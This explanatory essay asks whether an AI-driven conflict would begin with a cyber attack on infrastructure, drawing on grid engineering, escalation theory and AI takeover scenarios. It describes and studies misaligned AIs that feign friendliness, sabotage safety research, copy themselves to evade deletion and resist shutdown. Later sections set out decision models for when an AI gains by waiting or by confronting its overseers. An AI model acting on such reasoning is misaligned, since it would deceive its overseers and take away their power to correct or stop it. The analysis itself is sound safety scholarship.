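# Whether an AI-driven conflict would begin with a cyber attack on infrastructure

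## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Security researchers have begun to plan for the chance that AGI will cause a war, fight in one, or turn against the people who built it. Many accounts of such a conflict open with a cyber attack, an operation against computer systems that disrupts or damages something. In these accounts, power grids fail and networks go down before anyone fires a weapon. The likelihood of this sequence depends on some practical facts about hacking and electricity, and on what "AI-driven conflict" and "begin" mean, since each can mean several things.

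### Three conflicts under one name

An AI-driven conflict could be one between people and a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Such a conflict could happen without any government wanting it. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, the RAND Corporation researcher Mitre (2025) described the extreme case, in which an AGI with advanced programming skills breaks out of its confinement, operates across the internet on its own and resists being turned off. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) calls such systems "rogue AIs" and suggests that they might arise if an AI pursues a flawed measure of what its makers wanted to an extreme, if its goals drift over time, or if it seeks power because power helps with most goals.

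A government could also use AGI as a weapon. Mitre asked the senators what Washington would do if a laboratory announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. A state with such a tool might attempt a first strike, an attack that opens a conflict and aims to leave the other side unable to retaliate. Mitre describes a cyber strike that completely disables the enemy's ability to strike back by cyber means. The targets would be the enemy's hackers and their systems, and might not include its power stations.

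States might go to war over AGI before anyone has it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, another RAND paper, trace this danger to the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A government that believes this and expects to lose the race has a motive for preventive war, which means attacking now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. The preprint *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* covers this incentive to attack, whether to secure AGI's advantages or to deny them to a rival. Mitre pointed out that governments' perceptions could matter as much as the technology, so a wrong guess about a rival's progress might be enough to prompt an attack.

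These conflicts give an attacker different reasons to hit a power grid or spare it. A state that plans to invade a neighbor might want that country's bases and cities without power on the first night. A state that wants to stop a rival's AGI project cares about a few data centers and laboratories, and a national blackout is an imprecise way to disrupt them. A misaligned AI needs electricity to run, which gives it a reason to spare the grid. Even a confident answer for one conflict is therefore weak evidence about the others.

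These cases may be hard to tell apart in practice, since investigators who find a sabotaged control system may not know whether a foreign government or a runaway AI did it. Mitre's list also includes AGI as a "malicious mentor" that helps people without expertise to build weapons, including computer viruses. Such people might well black out a city, but that would be crime or terrorism with better tools, which is a different problem from a war fought by, with or over AGI.

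### What counts as the first step

The first step of a conflict could mean the first hostile act of any kind (including one that does no harm for years), the first act that does damage, or the first act that people notice.

The case of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government ties to the Chinese state, shows how much the choice matters. In February 2024 US agencies warned that the group had stayed undetected in some American networks for over five years, as OODA Loop reported in *US Says China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers ‘Pre-Positioning’ for Cyberattacks Against Critical Infrastructure* (2024). Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access to a system in peacetime to attack it later. TSA's *US and International Partners Publish Cybersecurity Advisory* (2024) describes a wider shift in Chinese activity from spying to pre-positioning.

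If a war between the two countries had begun in 2025 with a missile strike on an air base, the first hostile act would have been a cyber operation from 2019 or earlier, but the first damage would have come from the missile. People would have noticed the intrusion first, years after it happened and at least a year before the missile strike.

If any hacking counts as a cyber attack, an AI-driven conflict would almost certainly begin with one, and the question is not very interesting. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn 2025) reviews 48 features that earlier scholars thought characterized cyber conflict. One is constant contact, meaning that rival states' hackers probe and repel each other all the time, even in peacetime, while armies seldom meet. Cyber operations will therefore precede any war between large states. Similarly, a misaligned AI that copied itself onto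 a server its developers did not control would have committed an intrusion, even if it broke nothing.

The useful debate is about whether a cyber attack on infrastructure would cause the first damage. The first hostile act, the first harm and the first sign anyone notices can happen far apart in time, though stories of a hacked power grid usually combine them in a single blackout. Sabotage can also cause damage before anyone sees it, as in Lohn's example of a change to a centrifuge's settings. Detection still matters because governments can only respond to what they have seen.

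AI could bring the three moments closer together. Lohn expects that if AI makes intrusions faster, attackers will have less need to hide inside a network for years. They could wait to break in until they were ready to strike, and the first hostile act might then come only hours before the first damage.

### Kinds of cyber operation

A cyber operation is any intrusion into computer systems, whether to spy, to disrupt or to destroy. The US military's manual on the subject, *JP 3-12*, in its 2018 edition, draws the main line between exploitation and attack. Exploitation covers spying, and also the steps that prepare an attack: gaining and keeping access, moving to better positions inside a network, placing tools there. It usually works only while it stays hidden. Attack takes some function away from the system's users, so they find out sooner or later. (The Pentagon issued a newer edition in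 December 2022. It also holds that the law of war covers cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).)

Spying copies information and leaves the system working, and pre-positioning leaves it working too. Pre-positioning is most like planting explosives under a bridge in a country at peace, except that hidden access can also be used for spying. Lohn notes that hackers can easily turn a spying campaign into a damaging one, and that the attacker may not yet have decided which it is. So a government that finds foreign hackers in its water system has to guess at their purpose. Lohn raises the possibility that defenders who capture an AI intruder could question it in a sealed test environment and learn what it would have done. But the attacker could probably update such an agent at any time, which makes its answers less useful.

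*JP 3-12* defines disruption as complete but temporary denial and degradation as partial loss, which planners specify as a percentage of capacity. The manual also describes manipulation, in which false data causes a physical failure while the network appears to run normally. The owner of a disrupted computer can often restore it, which is seldom possible with a bombed target. Lohn reports that most cyber attacks have been small and reversible, with exceptions such as NotPetya, a 2017 malware outbreak that cost billions of dollars. But Lohn cautions that this record comes from a period of relative peace between the major cyber powers, so it may reflect what they chose to do more than what they could do.

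Destruction is complete and irreparable loss. Under the US manual, planners judge "irreparable" against the length of the conflict, because owners can rebuild most things given time. A machine that takes four years to replace therefore counts as destroyed in any shorter war.

An attack can aim at destruction and still cause little visible harm. On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, hackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's cyber response team, compares the attacks to arson and concludes that their only purpose was destruction. But electricity and heat kept flowing. Paganini (2026), in *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*, reports that only communications were cut and that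 CERT Polska linked the attackers to Russia's FSB security service.

All cyber attacks differ from physical force (bombs, missiles, drones, troops or robots) in several ways, most of which Lohn discusses. Satellites can watch an army assemble but cannot see attack code. Distance hardly matters. Finding out who carried out an attack (attribution) can take months or years. A defender who gets a warning can often defeat a hacking tool with a simple change, so attackers depend on surprise, unlike an army with overwhelming numbers. That fragility also makes results hard to predict, and an attack may fail or spread to systems the attacker never meant to touch.

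What intruders can do also depends on which computers they have reached. A power company's office network handles email, billing and records. Separate computers, called operational technology, run physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and turbines. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *operational technology* to include any programmable system that directly detects or causes a physical change. Someone inside the office network can steal customer lists or freeze the payroll, but to open a breaker they must also reach the operational computers.

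US agencies judged "with high confidence" that Volt Typhoon had settled in office networks to take that step, according to an advisory that The Record quotes. By May 2026 the US cyber defense agency, CISA, was warning that Chinese hackers had access that could "disrupt and destroy" American operational technology, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Two months later CISA (2026) and its partners published advice on how operators can prepare to cut their vital equipment off from other networks in a crisis. They regard physical separation as the most effective protection. It helps most when an operator has enough warning to make the cut in time.

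### How a power grid works and fails

A grid stores very little electricity compared with what it carries, so power stations must produce almost exactly as much as customers use at every moment. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its normal value (50 cycles per second in Europe, 60 in North America). If supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises. Operators must also keep voltage, which is something like pressure in a water pipe, within limits in each part of the grid.

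Automatic protective devices monitor the grid's generators, lines and transformers. When frequency, voltage or current leaves the safe range, they disconnect the affected equipment within a fraction of a second to protect it from damage. The remaining lines and generators then take on more load, and any that exceed their own limits disconnect too. A power failure that spreads this way is called a cascading blackout.

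Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, ranks it as the most severe failure of the European power system in over 20 years. The blackout affected around 60 million people, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. Excess voltage drove the cascade more than overloaded lines did. As generators disconnected, voltage rose quickly, which made more generators disconnect. The sequence took about 90 seconds. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts, all of its demand at that moment, according to Digital Substation. The rest of Europe's grid had no significant disturbance.

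According to the expert panel's final report, which ENTSO-E (2026) published almost eleven months after the blackout, a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage control and other technical factors caused it, not an attack. The delay matters here because people notice a blackout within seconds but may not learn for a long time whether an attack caused it.

Power was restored much sooner than the cause was explained. After a total blackout, operators start up a few power stations that can run without outside electricity, build small working islands around them and then join the islands together. Some early attempts failed, but Portugal's transmission system was fully restored by 00:22 the next day and Spain's by 04:00, according to Power Peak Digest. Recovery took longer after the North American blackout of August 2003, which covered an area with about 50 million people. The interim investigation,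 *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2003), found that parts of the United States waited two days for power. Parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Even so, recovery on this scale takes hours or days, because protective devices disconnect most of the equipment before it breaks.

Large transformers damaged in an attack could take years to replace. They raise the voltage of electricity for transmission and lower it again at the far end. Manufacturers build the biggest ones to order, often for a particular site. In the United States the wait for a new one has already reached as much as four years, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026), and a new American factory from Hitachi Energy, one of the main suppliers, will not open until 2028. Power Magazine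 puts the wait for large units at more than two years and reports that demand for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid has grown 274 percent since 2019. Operators can usually cope with losing a single transformer by rerouting power or bringing in a spare, so a long national outage would require damage at many sites at once.

An attacker who only trips breakers can cut power for hours, or perhaps a day or two, unless they can keep knocking the grid down while operators restore it. An invasion or missile strike that relies on the blackout has to happen in that time.

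## The case that a cyber attack would come first

The argument for a cyber attack coming first is roughly that an AI runs on computers and has no army, so it must act through networks. It can also copy itself and work faster than people. Cyber weapons depend on surprise, which gives an advantage to whoever uses them first, and cutting power and communications slows the victim's response.

The claims about networks and copying come mostly from people who worry about a misaligned AI, while those about surprise and slowing the victim come mostly from scholars of conflict between states. Few writers accept all of these claims. Even together, they don't give a reason to think that an AI acting through networks would attack infrastructure.

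### What software can reach

An AI without a body needs some way to affect the physical world. It could use robots, or it could hack some of the many machines that computers already control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Nobody is known to have used AI to build Stuxnet, but it shows that code alone can operate machinery that the programmers never touch.

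Software can also keep operating outside human control for longer than robots can. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, consider AI agents that plan and carry out cyber operations entirely on their own. A rogue agent of this kind needs no fuel, ammunition or maintenance crew, whereas an armed drone that escapes its operators soon runs out of the first two. For that reason, they compare a single rogue machine to an industrial accident.

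This part of the argument weakens as automation spreads. If companies and armies hand control of robots, vehicles and drones to AI systems, a misaligned AI might have physical force available from the start. An AI can also act through people. AISafety.info's introduction to how an AI might take control lists earning money and persuading people alongside hacking, and notes that Bitcoin's inventor made billions anonymously. An AI that can hire people does not need to hack a building's computers to get something done inside. The claim that an AI can act only through networks is most plausible if the AI appears early, while people still do most of the physical work and watch closely what they do on an AI's behalf.

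### Copies and speed

The number of AI copies matters even without superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work). Suppose that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 computing operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. With the same number of operations, the computers used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year.

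The inputs are guesses, and the developer would have to pay for the same amount of computing again after the training run. Still, a population of that size, with the skills of good engineers and a common goal, would be dangerous even if it could act only through the internet.

Copying also makes an AI hard to remove. Dubber and Lazar describe an agent that spreads pieces of itself across machines in many countries and keeps spares, so that it can repair itself when defenders delete some. Defenders could never be certain that they had found every piece. Dubber and Lazar concede that a model split across distant machines would run slowly and need a lot of bandwidth, but they think a well-funded state could solve this engineering problem within a few years. They also argue that defenders might not notice such large files moving around, since thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from big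 companies without being detected in time.

Lohn is more doubtful about how much AI would speed up an attack. Computers already copy files and encrypt disks about as fast as the hardware allows, and if one stage of an operation stays slow, the whole operation does. Defenders can also slow an intruder down, for example by requiring a person to approve the deletion of important files. An AI working inside a victim's network can use only the computing power it can take unnoticed, unless it sends data out and risks discovery, while the defender can run the largest model it can afford. Lohn does not conclude that defenders would win, because attack and defense are different tasks and AI may help more with one than the other.

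An AI's ability to copy itself is better evidence that it could survive than that it would attack early. An agent with thousands of hidden copies has less to lose if it is caught, so it has less reason to hurry.

### Why cyber weapons favor the first move

Healey and Jervis (2020) set out the general theory in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*. They argued that whether cyber operations make war more likely depends on how close the two sides already are to war. Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, still ranked the question of whether cyber operations make war more likely among the most debated in the field.

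In quiet times, hacking tends to relieve pressure, because it gives leaders a way to act without killing people. In June 2019 President Trump called off air strikes on Iran that might have caused about 150 casualties, and allowed a cyber attack on Iranian computer systems instead. Iran did not respond with violence.

In an acute crisis, Healey and Jervis expect the effect to reverse, which they call the escalation inversion. Once war looks likely anyway, each side has several reasons to use its cyber weapons at once:

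- A hacking tool may stop working when the victim changes its systems, so a state that waits may lose it. Healey and Jervis compare this to Japan's position in 1941. Japan had torpedoes that worked in shallow harbors, and the advantage would last only until the Americans found a counter.
- Many cyber attacks kill nobody and do damage that the victim can reverse. An early shot can therefore look cheap, even to a government that would hesitate to fire a missile.
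- A rival with frightening cyber forces and poor defenses is a tempting target. The Cold War analyst Albert Wohlstetter made a similar point about American bombers, which sat on bases close to the Soviet Union where they were both threatening and easy to hit.

Jim Miller, once the third-ranking official at the Pentagon, said that the incentives to open a war with a major attack in cyberspace and outer space "are enormous." Healey and Jervis suggest that cyber weapons could help bring on a third world war, as mobilization timetables helped bring on the first, when governments rushed because they feared being late.

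As evidence for the escalation inversion, Healey and Jervis point to the growth of cyber forces. The Pentagon's central cyber unit had about 25 people in 1998, and its successor had at least 6,200 in 2018. This growth shows that governments take cyber weapons seriously. For this theory, leaders' beliefs about the weapons matter more than how well the weapons perform, since a leader who wrongly expects a first strike to work may still order one. But Healey and Jervis also accept that, up to 2020, no state had answered a cyber attack with traditional military force. The escalation inversion is a forecast about a kind of crisis that the major powers had not yet had with each other.

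Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan call cyber weapons imperfect tools of escalation, because a state may have nothing ready when a crisis arrives suddenly and cannot be sure what an attack will do. Healey and Jervis reply that governments facing war would accept more risk and use what they have. This seems plausible for a government that thinks it is about to be attacked, but less so for one that needs the attack to work, such as an invader whose troops will be exposed if the defenders' radios are still on.

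The claim that a blackout slows the response has a similar weakness. Some strategists imagine a cyber raid that leaves the victim too confused to react, or makes its leaders choose between starting a war and accepting a loss. But hackers hold no territory, and the historian Lawrence Freedman expects the victims to respond, perhaps with ordinary military force, "even as they struggled to get the lights back on."

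A state can meet Freedman's objection by sending missiles or troops during the blackout, but a misaligned AI with no army cannot. Lacking a body is supposed to push the AI toward hacking, but it also leaves the AI with no way to exploit a blackout. The attack would reveal the AI and gain it a day or two. For the blackout to help, the AI would need another force ready, such as robots, a biological weapon or human allies, and an AI with those might not need the blackout.

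### How AI changes the reasons to go first

Lohn started from this theory and asked how better AI would change it. Lohn reviewed 48 features of cyber conflict that Healey, Jervis and a colleague had collected, including that cyber weapons are likely to be first-strike weapons. Lohn also weighed nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders. Lohn calls the assessments preliminary, and for most of them the effect of AI could go either way.

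AI could weaken or strengthen the pressure to "use it or lose it", which pushes attackers to use a hacking tool before defenders fix the weakness it exploits. If AI lets an attacker break in and do damage quickly, the attacker can find a new way in whenever it needs one and has less reason to use an old one early. If AI instead helps defenders find and fix weaknesses faster, each tool has a shorter life and the pressure grows. Lohn expects that attackers would then seldom succeed. The pressure to strike early may therefore be strongest when a strike is least likely to work, which makes a crippling first blow less likely.

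A very strong attacker might not need surprise. If AI made attackers so good that a warning no longer helped their victims, they could announce the target in advance. The victim would have to believe them and might disconnect the system, which could give the attackers what they wanted without an attack. Lohn thinks it is far from clear that AI will give anyone such an advantage. The theory that cyber weapons come first therefore works best for an attacker of middling strength, who can do damage only if the defender is unprepared.

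Faster intrusions also favor opening with a cyber attack because they need less preparation. One explanation for Russia's limited cyber results in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine is that its hackers had too little time to prepare. AI could make a cyber attack possible even when a government decides on war late. The victim would also get less warning from its own networks, though it could still watch troop movements and political statements, which AI will not speed up as much.

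AI would also let leaders try many cyber attacks at once. They hesitate to rely on these attacks now because any one may fail. Suppose an attacker wants to cause havoc and doesn't mind which of 50 targets is damaged. With an independent 5 percent chance of success at each target, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent.

A national blackout is harder, because many attacks have to succeed together. If the attacker has a 90 percent chance at each of ten sites, the chance of getting all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. Both calculations treat the attempts as independent, which understates the attacker's chance in the second case, because many organizations use the same software and one flaw could open several sites at the same time. Lohn thinks AI could make such shared weaknesses more common if a few AI systems write most of the world's code, or less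 common if developers instruct those systems to vary their work.

### From networks to infrastructure

Even if an AI would act early and mainly through networks, it could use them for many things other than attacking power stations. The inference that it would attack infrastructure is the weakest step in the argument, and writers on AI takeover have said surprisingly little about it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, an AI could use hacking to steal hardware, money and infrastructure and to escape human control. These are all ways of gaining things, and an AI that stole a data center would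 need it to keep working and have power.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence 8* also gives a reason to doubt that a blackout would come early. In its takeover sequence, the AI first prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly and escaping from its developers if it has to, and acts openly only afterwards. Much of the hacking would happen during the secret stage, when a blackout would ruin the plan. On this account, the first hostile act could well be a cyber operation, but the first damage would come later and might have another cause.

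Accounts with hundreds of millions of AI copies follow much the same order. The copies earn money, recruit people, and find somewhere to run that nobody can shut down. They may also break into computers all over the world, until they can disable or control most of their opponents' equipment. This cyber attack comes near the end, and its main purpose is to stop armies from fighting back. Cutting off the public's electricity is at most a side effect.

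AISafety.info's list includes hacking, self-copying, new weapons and "things we've never thought of at all." It does not put them in order, and no item on it is about power or water.

Scholars of state conflict expect attacks on infrastructure, but Healey and Jervis worry most that a state will be tempted to think it can blind or disarm its rival by hitting its cyber forces, its satellites or the systems that control its nuclear weapons. The disabling cyber strike that Mitre describes has similar targets. If surprise works only once, an attacker has good reason to use it on whatever its rival could retaliate with.

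Dubber and Lazar come closest to explaining why an AI would attack infrastructure. In their account, a government builds it for that purpose, because the threat of mass disruption is a useful way to coerce a rival, so they expect military agents to target electricity, fuel and water. An agent that escaped, or went wrong after its release, would already have the tools and the targets, so the argument doesn't require a misaligned AI to have its own reason for causing a blackout. Dubber and Lazar also think these agents will arrive long before superintelligence, although in mid-2025 they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed one.

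Their argument gives more reason to expect an attack on infrastructure than to expect that attack to come first. One reason they give for building such agents is to have a "cyber dead hand," a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy kills a country's leaders or cuts the country off from the internet. They think this would appeal to smaller states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. But because a dead hand is meant to retaliate, it would start a conflict only by mistake, perhaps after misclassifying an accidental outage as an attack.

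They also expect an escaped agent to be persistent, hard to see and active only now and then, rather than "a dramatic single-event threat." In the example they work through in detail, a government tells its agent to disrupt another country's election, and the agent wipes the electoral commission's records shortly before polling day. Such an attack could start a serious crisis without cutting off the power supply.

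Other writers assume an infrastructure failure because they need a scenario. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates the cost of several published AI disaster scenarios. In one of them, from a 2025 work by Kalra and Boudreaux, hospitals, ports and other infrastructure "slow to a crawl." The estimate compares the cost to that of a severe hurricane, with Hurricane Sandy in 2012 as the lower bound and Hurricane Maria in 2017 as the upper. This is a reasonable way to think about the damage, but it gives no reason to expect the event. The story also begins with a widely adopted system that had been reducing the number of incidents, not with an attack by a hostile AI. People later pull systems offline because they no longer trust it. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, in which players face an attack they cannot trace, is likewise a test of how people respond, not a forecast.

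Several critics have complained that takeover stories omit the steps that would lead to a takeover. Dubber and Lazar make this criticism of AI safety researchers in general. They argue that Bostrom and others show that a catastrophe is conceivable without showing how it would happen, and that Hendrycks and colleagues offer only a "high-level conjecture" about how people would lose control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes the point more mildly, calling for "concrete causal mapping" from a risk's source to the harm.

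The usual reply, an analogy with chess, doesn't help predict how a conflict would begin. AISafety.info says "we don't know how, exactly" a superintelligence would win, but a beginner playing Magnus Carlsen can be sure of losing without being able to predict his moves. This is a fair answer to someone who doubts that a superintelligence could win at all. But if people cannot foresee the moves of a much cleverer opponent, they have no grounds for naming its first one, and a confident forecast of hacked power grids is as suspect as any other.

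Skeptics also object that new weapons need factories, materials and years of testing, however clever the designer is. If they are right, an AI is unlikely to take over quickly with a newly invented weapon, and one in a hurry would have to use what already exists, such as weaknesses in computer networks. A takeover would then be less likely overall, but hacking would be a larger part of any remaining attempts.

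## The case that an AI would wait, or would not need to attack

If an AI's chances of beating humanity improve every month, it would do better to wait than to rush into a cyber attack. Causing a blackout now would gain it little and would warn people who can still switch it off. Several writers therefore expect such a conflict to begin unnoticed, or expect no attack at all.

### Hiding until it can win

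Bostrom's takeover sequence includes a covert phase, when the AI prepares in secret and pretends to be friendly, because people can switch off a weak AI but may be unable to stop a strong one. An AI that expects to grow stronger therefore gains by looking harmless until it is strong.

It is less clear how strong an AI must be before it acts. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that a rational takeover attempt needs only "some realistic chance of success" in the AI's own estimate. That is much less than certainty, and an AI might act anywhere between the two.

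Two scenarios from 2025 show what the covert phase might look like. AI 2027, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Governments carry out the first cyber attacks in the story. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models, and the US president retaliates with cyber attacks meant to sabotage DeepCent. The attacks do no serious immediate damage because China has cut its main data center zone off from outside networks.

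By September OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, has goals of its own and secretly works against the company. It does not try to escape, because it will get to design its successor if it stays trusted. It holds back on the small part of safety research that might expose it. Researchers catch it anyway and a whistleblower tells the press, but an oversight committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using the model.

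Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, could plausibly launch an open coup in December 2027, but it holds off because people could probably still shut it down. It spends 2028 winning over officials, entering the military and directing the building of robot factories. In 2029 it and the Chinese AI agree to design a successor together that serves both their interests, and this successor waits "unusually long (by human standards) before its betrayal." In mid-2030 it kills most people with biological weapons. This first open attack by an AI comes nearly three years after Agent-4's first hostile act, and no AI attacks a power grid in between.

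*My response to AI 2027* (2025) disputes the last step, arguing that a biological attack would be far from certain to succeed if the defenders also had powerful AI. If so, the AI would be less likely to win, but a cautious AI would also have more reason to keep waiting.

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) tells a faster story with a similar order of events. An AI named U3 secretly takes control of its creators' computers, sabotages their safety measures and spreads copies of itself abroad, including to rival countries. It then uses fabricated intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers before releasing biological weapons. Although the AI's first hostile act is a cyber operation, the first open violence is between human armies.

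These scenarios are concrete guesses, as Kokotajlo and colleagues admit. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both assume that the AI grows stronger relative to humanity over time. If people or other AIs were catching up, the same reasoning would favor acting sooner.

### Control that people hand over

A misaligned AI might never need to seize infrastructure. *Takeover Not Required* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people will willingly give AI control of power grids, finance and the internet, and will miss any chance to take it back. MIRI campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, though the essay represents its author's views and not necessarily MIRI's.

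The argument starts from the incentives of ordinary companies, which put the best AI they can get into any system where it saves money or lives. The AI most able to threaten humanity will probably be the best one available, so it will probably be running much of the economy already.

Competition then weakens oversight. Suppose two investment firms use equally good AIs to trade shares. One firm's staff check the reasons for every recommendation, while the other firm follows its AI blindly. Once the AIs reliably beat human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

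Humans could in principle take control back from AI, but people who do not trust each other would have to agree to do it. After Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the nation's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute. A government that wanted to shut down AI for days would also have to persuade people that the threat was real. The shutdown would do more harm as people used AI more. If a hospital's AI saved an extra hundred lives a week, removing it would look like killing a hundred patients a week.

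*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) takes the same idea further. In one of its five stories, robots take over most jobs and then most political power. Solar panels for machines become more profitable than farms, and people starve. Some of them riot and the machines kill them, but nobody planned to exterminate humanity, and no opening attack starts the conflict.

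This version of the argument is most convincing where quick decisions earn money and mistakes cost little, as in share trading. But the company that runs a region's power lines usually has no competitor, and a mistake can black out a city. Such companies may be slow to let an AI open and close breakers without supervision, even if they use it for forecasting and maintenance.

If people hand control of infrastructure to an AI, it will have less reason to attack and more ability to do harm. It could cause a blackout without hacking, since it would already control the grid. It might not need to threaten one either, because people who depend on its services would be reluctant to switch it off.

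### A quiet strike on a rival AI

The pseudonymous writer A. Nobody argues in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that an AI's first target would be another AI, because a rival of similar ability is more dangerous to it than people are. The rival would also be easier to destroy, since that would mean corrupting its software and deleting its backups, while killing humanity would take physical force on every continent.

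The attacker would want the strike to look like an accident. Researchers would find that an advanced system had stopped working, fail to identify a cause and start again. On this account the first sign of an AI conflict would be a series of unexplained failures in AI laboratories. Power grids would collapse much later, during the final attack on people, which would also involve biological weapons and drones.

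If this is right, the first damage would come from a cyber attack on a developer's computers, and the public would be unaffected. Electricity could still be involved, because A. Nobody includes data centers' power sources among the physical targets. Cutting power to one building would be a much smaller operation than causing a national blackout.

A. Nobody calls a war between AIs "a near certainty", but the argument does not support that. A single surviving backup could restore the victim, and A. Nobody concedes that an attacker might delay if it could not find every backup. The AIs could also make a deal, though A. Nobody replies that one AI determined to destroy the others would force them all to strike first. In AI 2027, by contrast, the American and Chinese AIs avoid a fight by building a successor that serves both of them. It is hard to say which outcome is more realistic, since no one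 has seen two such systems bargain.

### What a war is worth

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a model that political scientists developed to explain why most disputes between states end without fighting. Two sides dispute resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, the war destroys a share d of the resources and the winner takes the rest. An AI whose chance of winning is p can therefore expect p(1 − d) from war.

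With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the AI. It gains by attacking only if peace would give it less than 0.4.

Humanity's expected value from the same war is also 0.4. Together the two sides expect 0.8 from war, whereas peace preserves the full value of 1. Both sides would therefore do better under any peaceful split that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6, and the more a war would destroy, the wider this range is.

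An attack on infrastructure makes war worth less to the attacker if it wants the infrastructure for itself. If ruined power stations raised the share of resources destroyed from 0.2 to 0.5, the expected value of war for an AI with a 0.5 chance of winning would fall from 0.4 to 0.25. The attack would have to raise that chance to 0.8 to make up for the loss.

Wars still happen, and Goldstein thinks the usual causes apply strongly to AIs and humans. One is disagreement about who would win. Scores on AI tests do not convert into odds of victory, there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and some people may refuse to believe that an AI could win. Suppose the two sides are dividing a pot worth 1, which war would shrink to 0.8. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and people put the AI's chance at 0.3, each side expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from war. No peaceful split can give both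 sides that much, because it would take 1.12.

The other main problem is that a deal may not last. If an AI is growing stronger, people cannot trust it to honor today's bargain once it could win a better one by force. Some bargains also change the balance of power. An AI that agrees to let people keep an off switch makes itself weaker, so it may resist that concession most.

Goldstein limits the analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power. It doesn't apply when one side is vastly stronger, because that side would lose almost nothing by going to war, like a person stepping on an anthill. For AI systems with roughly human-level power, Goldstein expects the fighting to be largely digital, over information or control of parts of the internet. This gives some support to the idea that a conflict would begin with a cyber attack, though control of the internet would be of little use if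 the attack cut off the power.

### When waiting pays

Adding time to Goldstein's formula shows why an AI might wait. Suppose an AI has a 0.3 chance of winning if it attacks now and would have a 0.8 chance later, and that fighting would destroy a fifth of what is at stake either way.

Attacking now is worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Attacking later is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if nobody shuts the AI down first. If s is the chance of a shutdown before then, waiting is worth 0.64 × (1 − s), which equals 0.24 when s is 0.625. Waiting is therefore better unless the AI expects more than a 62.5 percent chance of being shut down during the wait.

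The 62.5 percent threshold is high. If the risk of shutdown were 5 percent a month, the AI could wait about 19 months before the total risk reached that level. At 10 percent a month, it could wait about nine months.

Whether the AI should wait depends heavily on how much it expects to gain by waiting. If its chance of winning would rise only from 0.3 to 0.4, it should wait only if the risk of being shut down in the meantime is below 25 percent. If its chance would fall because people or rival AIs were improving faster, it should never wait for a better moment to fight.

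The example leaves out whatever the AI gains from peace in the meantime, which would strengthen the case for waiting. It also treats shutdown as a total loss, but an AI with hidden copies elsewhere would not lose everything.

### A model in which waiting never pays

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) reaches the opposite result with a different model. An AI earns one unit of reward in every period it keeps running, and in each period people shut it down with probability h. The AI can accept this risk, or confront people once, at a cost C, and then run forever.

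How much it cares about the future depends on a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. A reward one period away is worth γ times as much as the same reward now, so an AI with γ close to 1 is very patient. Accepting the risk is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)), and confronting people is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C. The AI does better by confronting them if

C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)).

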